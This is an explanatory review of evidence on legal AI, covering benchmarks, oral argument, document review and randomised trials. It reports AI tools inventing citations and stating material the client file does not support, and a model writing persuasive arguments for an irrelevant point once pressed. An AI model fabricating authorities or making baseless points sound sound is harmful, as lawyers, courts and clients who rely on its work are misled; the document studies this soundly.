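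An associate might not do much better than a score of 27%, so that score does not show that AI cannot do an associate's work. None of the tests without partial credit includes a score for lawyers. Mercor had experts redo 96 of its 480 tasks from scratch, but it used the exercise to check the instructions and time estimates, not to set a human score. The lawyers who averaged 69% on Vals's research questions would presumably have failed many of them under an all-or-nothing rule. The low scores show that a partner has to check the AI's work, as partners do with associates' work, but they cannot show how AI compares with associates until associates are given the Harvey tasks and marked in the same way.

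### How often research tools give false answers

In a Stanford study released in 2024 and published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They counted fabricated citations and real cases cited for something they did not decide, which are harder to catch because the case exists when someone looks it up. According to a summary by Drozdov and colleagues, the tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, and general-purpose models without such tools made up authorities far more often.

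Later measurements define errors differently, so they cannot be combined into a trend. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of answers contained every required point but failed because a web link was dead or did not lead to the authority claimed. The share of all answers with bad citations is at least that high, because the 4.3% excludes answers that had already failed for another reason.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the other outside version of Harvey's test, provides the most detailed recent figures. Three AI models grade each piece of work, and a further check compares it with the client's file. A statement that the file does not support counts as a material hallucination if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

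| Model | Tasks completed without a fault | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the requirements than any other model in the table, but it also invented the most, with an average of more than 1.5 serious errors per task. A checklist of required points rewards a model for what it includes, so an answer can meet every requirement and still contain a false statement that the checklist doesn't cover. Most of the tests described so far have this weakness.

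Astra for Law made about 0.03 serious errors per task, or one in every 33 tasks. This rate is not directly comparable with the 17% error rate in legal research, because the Harvey tasks supply the documents, and a model that stays close to them is less likely to make errors than one searching all of American law. OpenAI and Harvey also have commercial ties. OpenAI sells Astra for Law to legal technology companies, and its *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey among the customers that can build on it. One of the three graders is also an OpenAI model, though Artificial Analysis found little sign that graders favoured their own makers' products.

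Sellers also test their own products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is a vice president at the company, which chose the tasks and the standard, so the results deserve less weight than those of an outside test.

### Oral argument

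Mouchel and colleagues gave arguing in court an AI exposure score of 0, but Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, thinks it should be the first part of a lawyer's job to be automated. *Automating oral argument*, which he published in July 2025, describes an experiment with Williams v. Reed, a case he had argued the previous October. He gave Claude 4 Opus the briefs, the key precedents and a few tips on advocacy, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked in the real hearing. He used a synthetic voice to read the answers and spliced them into the court's recording.

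Unikowsky judged the result "an outstanding oral argument" and concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Claude answered without stumbling, and its answers showed knowledge of the record and included some arguments Unikowsky had not thought of. However, it misunderstood a few questions. Unikowsky argued that invented cases are less of a danger in oral argument than in research because an advocate is supposed to stick to material already in the briefs.

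The experiment is a good demonstration but a weak test, because it covers one case and only Unikowsky, who set it up, assessed Claude's performance. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the result striking but point out that the audio took substantial editing. A more serious problem is that the justices' questions were responses to a human advocate. Unikowsky left out a couple that made no sense after Claude's answers, and Claude never faced a follow-up to anything it had said. Much of the skill in oral argument lies in handling repeated questions on the same weak point. The transcript of the hearing had also been public for months before Claude 4 Opus came out, so the model may have seen it in training.

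Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition and was irrelevant to the case, supported the client's position. Claude objected, but wrote three fluent paragraphs when Unikowsky insisted. Unikowsky took this as proof of a mental ability that no human could match on the spot. It is also a reason for caution, because an advocate who can make any point sound respectable may lose the court's trust by making a bad one.

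*LegalWorld* (2026), a later graded test, runs models through a simulated lawsuit, from the first consultation to trial, and scores their trial statements for consistency, use of evidence and legal reasoning. GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus scored between 0.53 and 0.65 out of 1 on these courtroom skills, and between 0.52 and 0.85 on drafting. The models showed some skill at advocacy, but it was not their strongest area, though Unikowsky's argument would predict that it would be. Making statements in a simulated trial is very different from answering nine sceptical justices, and a blind comparison in which judges question both a model and a lawyer live would be far more informative.

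### Facts, clients and responsibility

One public sample question in Legal Research Bench resembles the compressor case. A Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company stops paying the finance firm that owns the trailers. According to a sample answer on Vals AI's page, the company has to keep paying because the deal counts as a "finance lease" under Virginia law. The deal qualifies partly because the company received a copy of the finance firm's purchase contract before signing the lease.

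The question explicitly includes that fact. A real client would probably say only that the trailers don't stay cold and that it has stopped paying for them. The lawyer would have to know that the purchase contract matters, ask whether the client ever saw it, and perhaps search old emails to find out when. In all of these tests, someone who already knew the answer chose which facts or documents to supply. Mercor's and Harvey's tasks come closest to practice because the model has to find the relevant pages in a large file, but it still can't ask the client what is missing.

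The correct answer may also be of little use to the client. The company owes roughly $238,000 over the rest of the lease for two trailers that don't work. It might negotiate a lower rent, pay for the repairs itself, or delay until the busy season ends. The best choice depends on how much cash it has and how much it will need this lender in future. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and advice to clients because such work has no single correct answer to mark against.

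A model loses one mark for a wrong answer, but a lawyer who gives the same answer may face a malpractice claim or professional discipline. The lawyer therefore has to decide which parts of a model's work to check. This would be easier if models reliably signalled when they were unsure, but Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether they do. Without such a signal, a lawyer responsible for all 208 of Gemini 4 Carbon's memos would have to check every one to find the 92 that fell short.

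## Document review: machines and human reviewers compared

A lawyer who uses AI for document review may have to vouch for decisions on a million documents, too many to check one by one. Lawyers faced this problem long before language models, because document review has been automated for longer than any other legal task. Researchers have also measured how well people review documents, whereas most newer tests of legal AI don't measure human performance.

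### Recall, precision and the discard pile

Suppose the compressor supplier collects one million emails and attachments, of which 10,000 are relevant to the refrigerator maker's request. The supplier's software marks 16,000 documents as relevant, and half of them are.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Discarded | 2,000 | 982,000 | 984,000 |
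| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review finds, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of the marked documents that are relevant, here 8,000 of 16,000, or 50%. Overall accuracy is useless as a measure because a program that discarded every document would be right on 99% of them, the same as the software.

Low precision wastes money and can give the other side material it has no right to see. Low recall is usually worse, since a court may penalise a party that fails to hand over evidence.

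In a real case nobody knows how many relevant documents are in the discard pile, so lawyers estimate the number from a random sample. If they read 1,500 documents from a discard pile of 984,000 and find three relevant ones, the estimate is 3 ÷ 1,500 × 984,000, or about 1,970 missed documents, which puts recall at about 80%. If they had found one, estimated recall would have been 92%, and with six it would have been 67%. With three, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 58% to 95%.

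Lawyers often report the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The rate here, 0.2%, is less impressive than it sounds, because it would have been only 1% if the software had found no relevant documents.

### Keyword searches and human readers

Lawyers can be badly wrong about what share of the relevant documents their searches have found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied the defence of a large corporate lawsuit with just under 40,000 documents. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and the paralegals kept revising each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found that many.

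Blair and Maron then took samples from the parts of the remaining collection most likely to hold relevant documents, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. Recall averaged 20% across the 40 requests they measured. This figure was an upper limit because they had not sampled the whole collection.

Precision averaged 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was useful, which helps explain their confidence. The keywords had failed because people describe the same thing in different ways. According to *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), the case concerned a San Francisco Bay Area train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The railway's side wrote of "the unfortunate incident", while the victims' side called it an accident or a disaster.

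Having lawyers read every document avoids this problem, but it is expensive and the readers disagree. Roitblat and colleagues studied a review that the telecoms company Verizon carried out for the US Justice Department when buying its rival MCI. It took 225 lawyers about four months to review 1.6 million documents, at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 a document. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 documents.

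The new teams agreed with the original decisions on 76% and 72% of the documents, and with each other on 70%. These figures overstate the reviewers' consistency, because most documents were irrelevant and easy to agree on. Of the 488 sampled documents that the original lawyers had marked relevant, one team marked 49% relevant and the other 54%.

Two commercial software systems agreed with the original review on 83% and 84% of documents, and Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software could be a reasonable substitute for human reviewers. The agreement figures are weak evidence for that, since a program that rejected every document would have agreed with the original review on 90%. Better evidence is that, measured against the original review, the software had about the same recall as the new teams and somewhat higher precision (27% and 29%, compared with 20% and 18%). But the original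 review is a poor standard, as Roitblat and colleagues acknowledged, because other lawyers would have decided it so differently.

### How software learns from reviewers

In technology-assisted review, also known as predictive coding, a lawyer who knows the case labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from those labels. It finds words and combinations of words that separate the two groups and gives each a weight. In the compressor case, "seal" and "leak" might get positive weights and "picnic" a negative one. The software then adds up the weights in every unread document and ranks the collection by score. An email about a leaking seal rises to the top even if nobody searched for "seal".

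*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a method that can start from a short query or a single relevant document. Reviewers read the highest-ranked documents, and the software uses their decisions to update the ranking as they go. They stop once relevant documents become rare, and can then sample the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

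The most influential comparison with manual review is *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), by Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist. They used the results of a 2009 exercise in which the US standards agency NIST had teams search 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Grossman and Cormack compared two teams that combined software with human judgment against law students and professional reviewers who had reviewed samples manually. A senior lawyer ruled on decisions that the teams disputed.

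Over five mock requests, the technology-assisted teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the manual reviewers. On average, the technology-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection for each request. The gap in precision was far too large to be chance, but the gap in recall was not statistically significant.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% as plain mistakes, 31% as misreadings of the instructions and only 4% as debatable. One request was for anything about destroying documents, and a reviewer had rejected an email containing the line "I'll be shredding 'till 11am".

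The comparison favoured the machines in one respect, because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams knowing that those two had done best. Cormack had also worked on one of the two. The difference in precision was still clear after they adjusted their statistics for the choice of teams. But on a request about football and gambling, the professional reviewers did as well as the software team.

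In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues objected that such studies had not shown that software could do without human training and final review. This is a fair point about the 2011 study, since on four of the five requests a person had read every document that the team handed over. Keeling and colleagues also reported that having people screen the software's choices raised precision from 81% to 96% and reduced recall by less than three percentage points. Grossman and Cormack replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (2021), a title taken from the article they were criticizing. They recalculated the result from other figures in that article and found that precision rose only to 89%, while recall fell from 75% to 72%. In a 2024 article, also titled *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied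 any material error. By either calculation, the screeners removed many irrelevant documents and a few relevant ones.

### Written instructions in place of examples

Review by a language model starts from the written protocol that lawyers already prepare for human reviewers, which describes the dispute and defines relevance. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study by the software company Relativity and the firm Redgrave Data, tested GPT-4 with such a protocol in a live legal matter. The software gives the model the protocol and a document, and the model returns a label, often with a reason and a quotation from the text. Lawyers compare the labels on a sample with their own decisions, revise the instructions to correct the model's errors, and run the model on the whole collection.

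Older software learns from each label a lawyer corrects, but changing a language model's decisions usually means changing its instructions. Older software also ranks documents, so lawyers can move the cut-off up or down, while a language model that sorts documents into a few categories gives them only a few possible cut-offs. Language models also need far more computing power.

The model's reasons can show a lawyer that it misinterpreted an abbreviation or the purpose of a meeting, but their value in practice is less clear. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes using a Relativity tool to find documents that a client could withhold as confidential legal advice. It reports that the tool's categories were very useful for deciding what to check first, but that its reasons were little used, and concludes that people still had to validate the results.

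### The Redgrave study and the argument over it

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of human and machine review. Its lead author was Robert Keeling, who had defended human reviewers in 2020. The firm used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry and a strict test of relevance. A document that discussed selling opioids counted as relevant only if it also showed compliance with federal rules, a violation of them or reckless disregard for them.

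*Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (Cimplifi, 2026) compares aiR, Relativity's language-model tool, with 24 human reviewers. One lawyer wrote the instructions for aiR. The human reviewers worked through documents in the order that Relativity's older learning software suggested. Cimplifi, which supplied the reviewers, says they did not know they were in a study. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of decisions, and found 73 relevant.

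Keeling's *Results Are In* reported recall of 88% for the language model and 64% for the human team. Precision was 29% for the model and 39% for the team. The model took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, and the human review took 1,123 hours. Relativity distributes the full report and calls the study independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Redgrave has kept its instructions to the model confidential, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

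The difference in recall comes from 17 of the 73 relevant documents (64 found, or 88%, against 47, or 64%), but it is too large to put down to chance. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and found that the older software had put 97% of the relevant documents in front of the reviewers, who then rejected about a third of them. The reviewers had read three-quarters of the collection to reach that 97%.

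The team's own quality check missed all of these mistakes because it sampled only the documents that the software had set aside, and the mistakes were among documents that people had already read and rejected. The check suggested that the review had found 100% of the relevant material, as Cameron noted in *Gen AI TAR*. The supplier's lawyers could make the same error in the compressor case if they sampled only the unread emails.

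Cormack and Grossman argue that the headline figures measure different tasks, because human reviewers made the final decisions in one workflow and the language model made them in the other. If the reviewers had made them in both, recall would have been 64% with the older software and 59.5% with the language model. They also trained their own older-style software on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, and it roughly matched the language model. They invented the method this software uses, so they too have a stake in the result.

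How much credit the language model deserves depends on whether the reviewers' rejections were mistakes. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack blamed reviewers for nearly all the misses they examined. In 2026 they stressed that competent reviewers can have different ideas of relevance, and that a high score may only mean that a reviewer's idea resembles the expert's. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) shows that information scientists were already divided on this question. The new data give some support to the model. Overlap with the expert's choices, measured as the number of documents both marked divided by the number either marked, was 32% for the human reviewers and 42% for the model when counting only documents it had rated as clearly relevant.

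The expert's judgments were not a perfect standard either. After he saw the model's reasons for marking as relevant 151 documents he had rejected, he changed 10 of them to relevant. Cameron points out that the reasons may have corrected his mistakes or merely persuaded him, and that nobody tested whether the model's reasons could also have led him to reject documents he had accepted.

The claimed 98% saving in hours is less certain than the recall figures. The 18 hours do not include time to read the documents the model marked. It marked about 22% of the sample, which implies about 10,000 documents in the whole collection. If the human team's 1,123 hours covered the 34,409 documents in its main pass, it read about 31 an hour. At that speed, 10,000 documents would take roughly 330 more hours, and the saving would be about 70%, which is still large. The 2,000 decisions Cormack and Grossman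 used for training would have taken about 65 hours at the same speed.

At an assumed $50 an hour, the human review would have cost about $1.60 per document read. The lawyer's 18 hours at $500 an hour would come to 20 cents per document, before the software fee. Relativity (2025) announced that it would include the tool in its standard price, but declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use that price covers or what it charges for further use. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the full cost per document.

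Relativity's own evidence is more favourable but deserves less weight. In a comparison of two similar cases, Relativity reported that checkers overturned 7.9% of the model's decisions and 16.4% of human reviewers'. *Kroll Reduces First-Pass Review Document Population by 90%*, a customer story about 80,000 documents, reports a recall of 94.4%, but a company is unlikely to publish a customer story about a review that went badly.

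### Contracts and invoices

On contract work, the best tool in Vals AI's February 2025 tests did as well as lawyers at extracting passages but not at redlining. Document review is much more like finding particular terms in a thousand leases than like deciding what a new lease should say.

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower task, checking law firms' invoices against a client's billing rules. On individual invoice lines, the best models scored 81% on a measure that combines recall and precision, while the best human group scored 43%. Human review cost an average of $4.27 an invoice, and the researchers estimated that models would cut this by 99.97%, to about a tenth of a cent. The researchers all worked for Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending, but the result is still plausible because billing rules are explicit and invoices are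 repetitive.

### How courts came to accept machine review

Courts require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, which made it easier for them to accept software. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved technology-assisted review in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. Peck cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, which he had commented on in draft. By 2015, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, he treated it as settled law that courts would let a party use the method if it wished. A year later he refused to force New York City to use it, reasoning that the party with the documents is usually best placed to choose how to search them.

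An English court followed in 2016 in Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property, where both sides wanted to use software to review about three million documents. The judge, Master Matthews, found nothing in the rules against it and no evidence that it would be less accurate than manual review. Reading everything would have cost several million pounds, while estimates for the software started at about £182,000.

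There are no equivalent rulings yet for language models. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) reported that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents to hand over. A lawyer who does so has to rely on general duties. Rule 26(g) of the US federal rules requires the lawyer to certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry, and courts in England and Wales require a reasonable and proportionate search. The reasoning in the earlier cases probably extends to language models, but a lawyer would need to test the combined work of people and software. The Redgrave result suggests that sampling only the discarded documents would be a weak defence.

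### What happened to the reviewers

Temporary lawyers are the most exposed to these tools. David Lola earned $25 an hour reviewing documents in North Carolina for the firm Skadden, Arps, or about $50,000 for a full year of work. He sued for overtime pay, which US law does not normally guarantee to practising lawyers. In 2015 a federal appeals court let his claim go ahead. Lola said he had only sorted documents by criteria that others had set, and the judges reasoned that someone doing work a machine could do entirely by itself was not practising law.

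Demand for these reviewers was already falling. Keeling and colleagues cited a job list that more than 14,000 temporary lawyers had used to look for work. Its operators said that as the technology improved, firms needed fewer temporary lawyers but more experts in managing electronic evidence. Keeling and colleagues concluded that there were fewer temporary lawyers and more forensic consultants and electronic discovery companies. The official US job figures do not count document reviewers separately, so the size of the fall is unknown. The fall would barely show up in the hours of large firms' own lawyers, who were already doing little document review when Remus and Levy studied their billing.

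Growth in the number of documents offset part of the saving. EDRM's *Workflow for Computer-Assisted Review in Relativity* reports that the median size of the largest tenth of cases on Relativity's software rose from 700,000 documents in 2009 to 1.8 million in 2011. With that much growth, reviewers could have used software to skip about 60% of the documents and still worked the same total hours.

With language models, document volumes would have to grow much faster to keep reviewers' hours the same. They would have to more than triple if people still read everything the model marks, as in the 70% estimate for Redgrave's documents, and grow about sixtyfold if people read none of it. Firms have a strong reason to keep some human reading, since one confidential email to a lawyer can do great damage if the other side gets it. But software is reducing that work as well. Above the Law's *RIP to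 Human First Pass Document Review* (2024) reported that the firm Troutman Pepper expected Relativity's tool to cut the time it spent looking for such documents by more than half.

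## Randomised trials of people doing legal work with AI

Lawyers who use AI usually ask it for a draft or a summary and then correct the result; they rarely hand it a whole case. A model's score when it works alone doesn't show how well lawyers work with it, because they might ignore good advice, accept bad advice, or take longer to check a memo than to write one.

Randomised trials assign AI tools by chance, so the people who get them are similar on average to those who don't. If the people with AI finish sooner or earn higher marks, the tool is the most likely reason. Comparing lawyers who already use AI with those who don't is much less useful, because the users may be younger, more curious or busier. Most trials in law so far have used students. In these trials, AI usually saved time, typically between 10% and 40% on a task, but the results on quality and learning were more mixed.

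### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the earliest of these trials, run in the summer of 2023. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota Law School had several hours of training in using GPT-4, then did four tasks typical of junior lawyers' work, with or without it. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

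| Task | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Memo to a client | −11.8% | −0.07 |

The time savings are large and the changes in quality are small. Even the contracts improved by less than the difference between a B and a B+, which is about 0.3 on the scale American universities use. GPT-4 helped least with the client memo, probably because a memo contains more analysis and less standard wording than a contract or a complaint.

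On the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, the weakest students improved the most, while fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time. A competent first draft from the model helps little if the student would have written a better one. If the same holds in firms, AI would narrow the gap in quality between weak and strong juniors' drafts, which is partly what firms pay for when they recruit from the top of the class.

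Choi and colleagues argue that their results are almost certainly a lower bound on how much AI can speed up legal work, because specialised tools were already better than GPT-4, lawyers would have months to practise, and models would keep improving. These are good reasons to expect better tools and more skilled users, but lawyers usually start a contract from one of their firm's earlier deals, so there is less drafting time for a model to save. The 32% saving could therefore be too high for an experienced lawyer with good precedents, even if it understates what the technology can do.

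### A retrieval tool and a reasoning model

In the autumn of 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a larger trial with 127 second- and third-year students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026). It tested two newer kinds of tool: Vincent AI, which is made by the legal research company vLex and uses retrieval, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works in steps.

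Every student did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's entry in the public AEA RCT Registry, describes the rotation. One group did the first task without AI, the second with Vincent and the third with o1-preview, then repeated the cycle. The other two groups started at different points in the cycle. Students therefore did each task under all three conditions, and no condition got all the best students.

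The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint, according to Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025). Law professors marked each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the researchers averaged the five marks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the results from the preprint.

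| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks that improved | +8% to +15% | +10% to +28% |
| Time, on the five tasks that got faster | −14% to −37% | −12% to −28% |
| Invented items, in total | 3 | 11 |

These quality gains were much more consistent than GPT-4's. They came mainly on litigation tasks, and neither tool improved quality on the only contract task, a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2023 trial, the contract task had shown the largest quality gain. Each trial included only one contract task, so both results are weak evidence about contract work in general.

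The students' work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Those who used o1-preview also produced deeper analysis on three of the six tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single complaint supplied by the researchers. A memo that reads better but is no more accurate earns a higher mark, so higher average marks don't necessarily mean more accurate work, and a client would care much more about whether its lawyer had read a cap on liability correctly.

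The 127 students did 254 pieces of work with each tool. The o1-preview group produced 11 inventions, about one for every 23 pieces, and the Vincent group produced 3. The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported that the Vincent group invented roughly as much as the students without AI did. Vincent's search of real cases could explain its lower count, but the numbers are small. If both tools were equally likely to cause an invention, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still happen about 6% of the time. The two tools also ran on different models (vLex had built Vincent on OpenAI's GPT-4o), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

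The published article reports that AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The preprint had given separate ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The article gives one range for both tools, but merging the old ranges would have produced 34% to 140%, so the researchers must also have changed the estimates or omitted some. The abstracts do not explain which. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had already used the new range in a later working paper.

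In every version, the productivity figure is easy to misread, and the separate figures for quality and time are more useful. The researchers defined productivity as the quality mark divided by the number of minutes. Even if o1-preview's largest gain in quality and largest saving in time had come on the same task, productivity would have risen by 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72 − 1), far below the preprint's 140%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated a ratio for each student and then averaged the ratios, which lets a few very fast students pull up the result. The measure can also rank bad work done quickly above good work done slowly. A worthless memo that gets a 1 after five minutes earns 0.2 points a minute, while a perfect 7 after an hour earns 0.12.

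The students reported those times themselves. The researchers registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after its listed end date, so we can't tell from the registration whether they chose their measures before seeing any data. On the other hand, neither OpenAI nor vLex paid for the study, although both gave the students free access.

### Pointing readers to the right passage

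Lawyers also spend a lot of time reading. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two ways AI could help with this by giving 206 law students legal complaints to assess. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw the complaint with AI-highlighted passages, some got both and some got neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the benefit.

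This may be because a summary is one more thing to read and check, while a highlight takes the reader straight to the relevant text. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, but a company that sells legal software is unlikely to have wanted the result on summaries.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI tool that helps people review requests for default judgments. A debt collector can request a default judgment when the person it has sued never responds, but court staff must first check that the paperwork proves the debt. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment,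 and 10% should have been for less money.

One randomised trial tested a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search a case file for evidence on each legal requirement. The tool recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the quotation or table it relied on, so the reviewer can check the original page. Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. They then reviewed real cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

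| Reviewer | Average accuracy per requirement |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Tool alone | 93% |
| Students with the tool | 94% |

The students with the tool made a little over half as many errors as those without it, and were 26% faster. They saved the most time where they had to search many pages for a date or an amount. The tool was especially useful for catching creditors who asked for more than they had claimed in the complaint. Students with the tool caught 94% of these cases, compared with 61% for those without it, though there were only 18 to find.

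Students using the tool were about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without the tool had judged correctly. A court that cared only about average accuracy would have little reason to pay for human review. But a court also needs someone to answer for the judgment, and occasional serious errors can occur even when average accuracy is high.

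The staff in Los Angeles have more experience than the students but less time, and they don't work from the study's checklist. None of the 92 requests in one of the researchers' samples had failed the court's review on these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The tool might therefore help the court more than it helped the students. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study to find out.

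The effect on jobs would be small even if the tool worked just as well there. At four minutes each, 30,000 reviews take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, so a 26% saving would free roughly 520 hours. The court could easily use that time to review the files more carefully.

### Whether using AI weakens legal reasoning

Many lawyers worry that juniors who let AI do the reading will never learn to reason about the law themselves. Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on both the 2023 and 2024 trials, shared that worry. He, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen tested it in a trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026. About 100 upper-level Minnesota students took part, and the AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

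Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the trial's four stages. First, each student played an associate whose partner wanted a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. The rule concerned restrictions that stay attached to goods when they change hands, a subject chosen to be unfamiliar. Half the students used Gemini for this memo. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or sources, and wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

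The first memos were 50% to 70% better with AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the students finished them faster. These students then wrote better second memos without AI than the students who had worked unaided from the start, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that they would do worse. On the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that Gemini had helped the students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo, the students' advantage on the second memo disappeared.

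Better notes could also explain the advantage, because the students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and those who had used Gemini had a better memo to consult. Adjusting for the quality of the first memo would remove the advantage under either explanation. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because the students had nothing to consult, and on those the researchers reported only that using AI had done no harm. The trial is good evidence against the prediction that students who used AI would be unable to manage without it, but weaker evidence that AI taught them anything.

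In the last stage, students with weak memos tended to improve them with Gemini, but those with strong memos often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects, plausibly, that tired students with little time let the model blur wording they had chosen carefully. But some high marks are partly good luck and some low marks partly bad luck, so a second round of marking would tend to lower the high marks and raise the low ones even if the memos had not changed. Since nobody revised without AI, the trial can't separate the two effects. The researchers' advice to avoid AI when tired or rushed is sensible anyway.

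The session lasted about three hours. Schwarcz stressed that it could not show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's skills, which he considers the biggest risk.

### Patent lawyers and legal aid staff

A trial with practising patent lawyers followed them for three months, which was much longer. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, describes the October 2026 working paper on the trial by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. They recruited 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, and 91 completed the trial. Some lawyers had access to a custom AI tool for drafting patent applications, which describe an invention and define what the patent would protect. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, two raters would score each test independently without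 knowing who had used AI.

With the tool, the quality of drafts rose by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.34 means that a typical draft written with AI would score higher than about 63% of those written without it. The improvement is moderate, but it is more convincing than the student results because these lawyers draft patents for a living.

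The researchers also had the lawyers review an application without AI. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better if they had used the AI tool for the previous 90 days. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that they had more strong results and more poor ones. Perhaps some juniors studied the tool's suggestions while others just accepted them. Senior lawyers already know what a good claim looks like, so they get useful practice from correcting the tool's suggestions.

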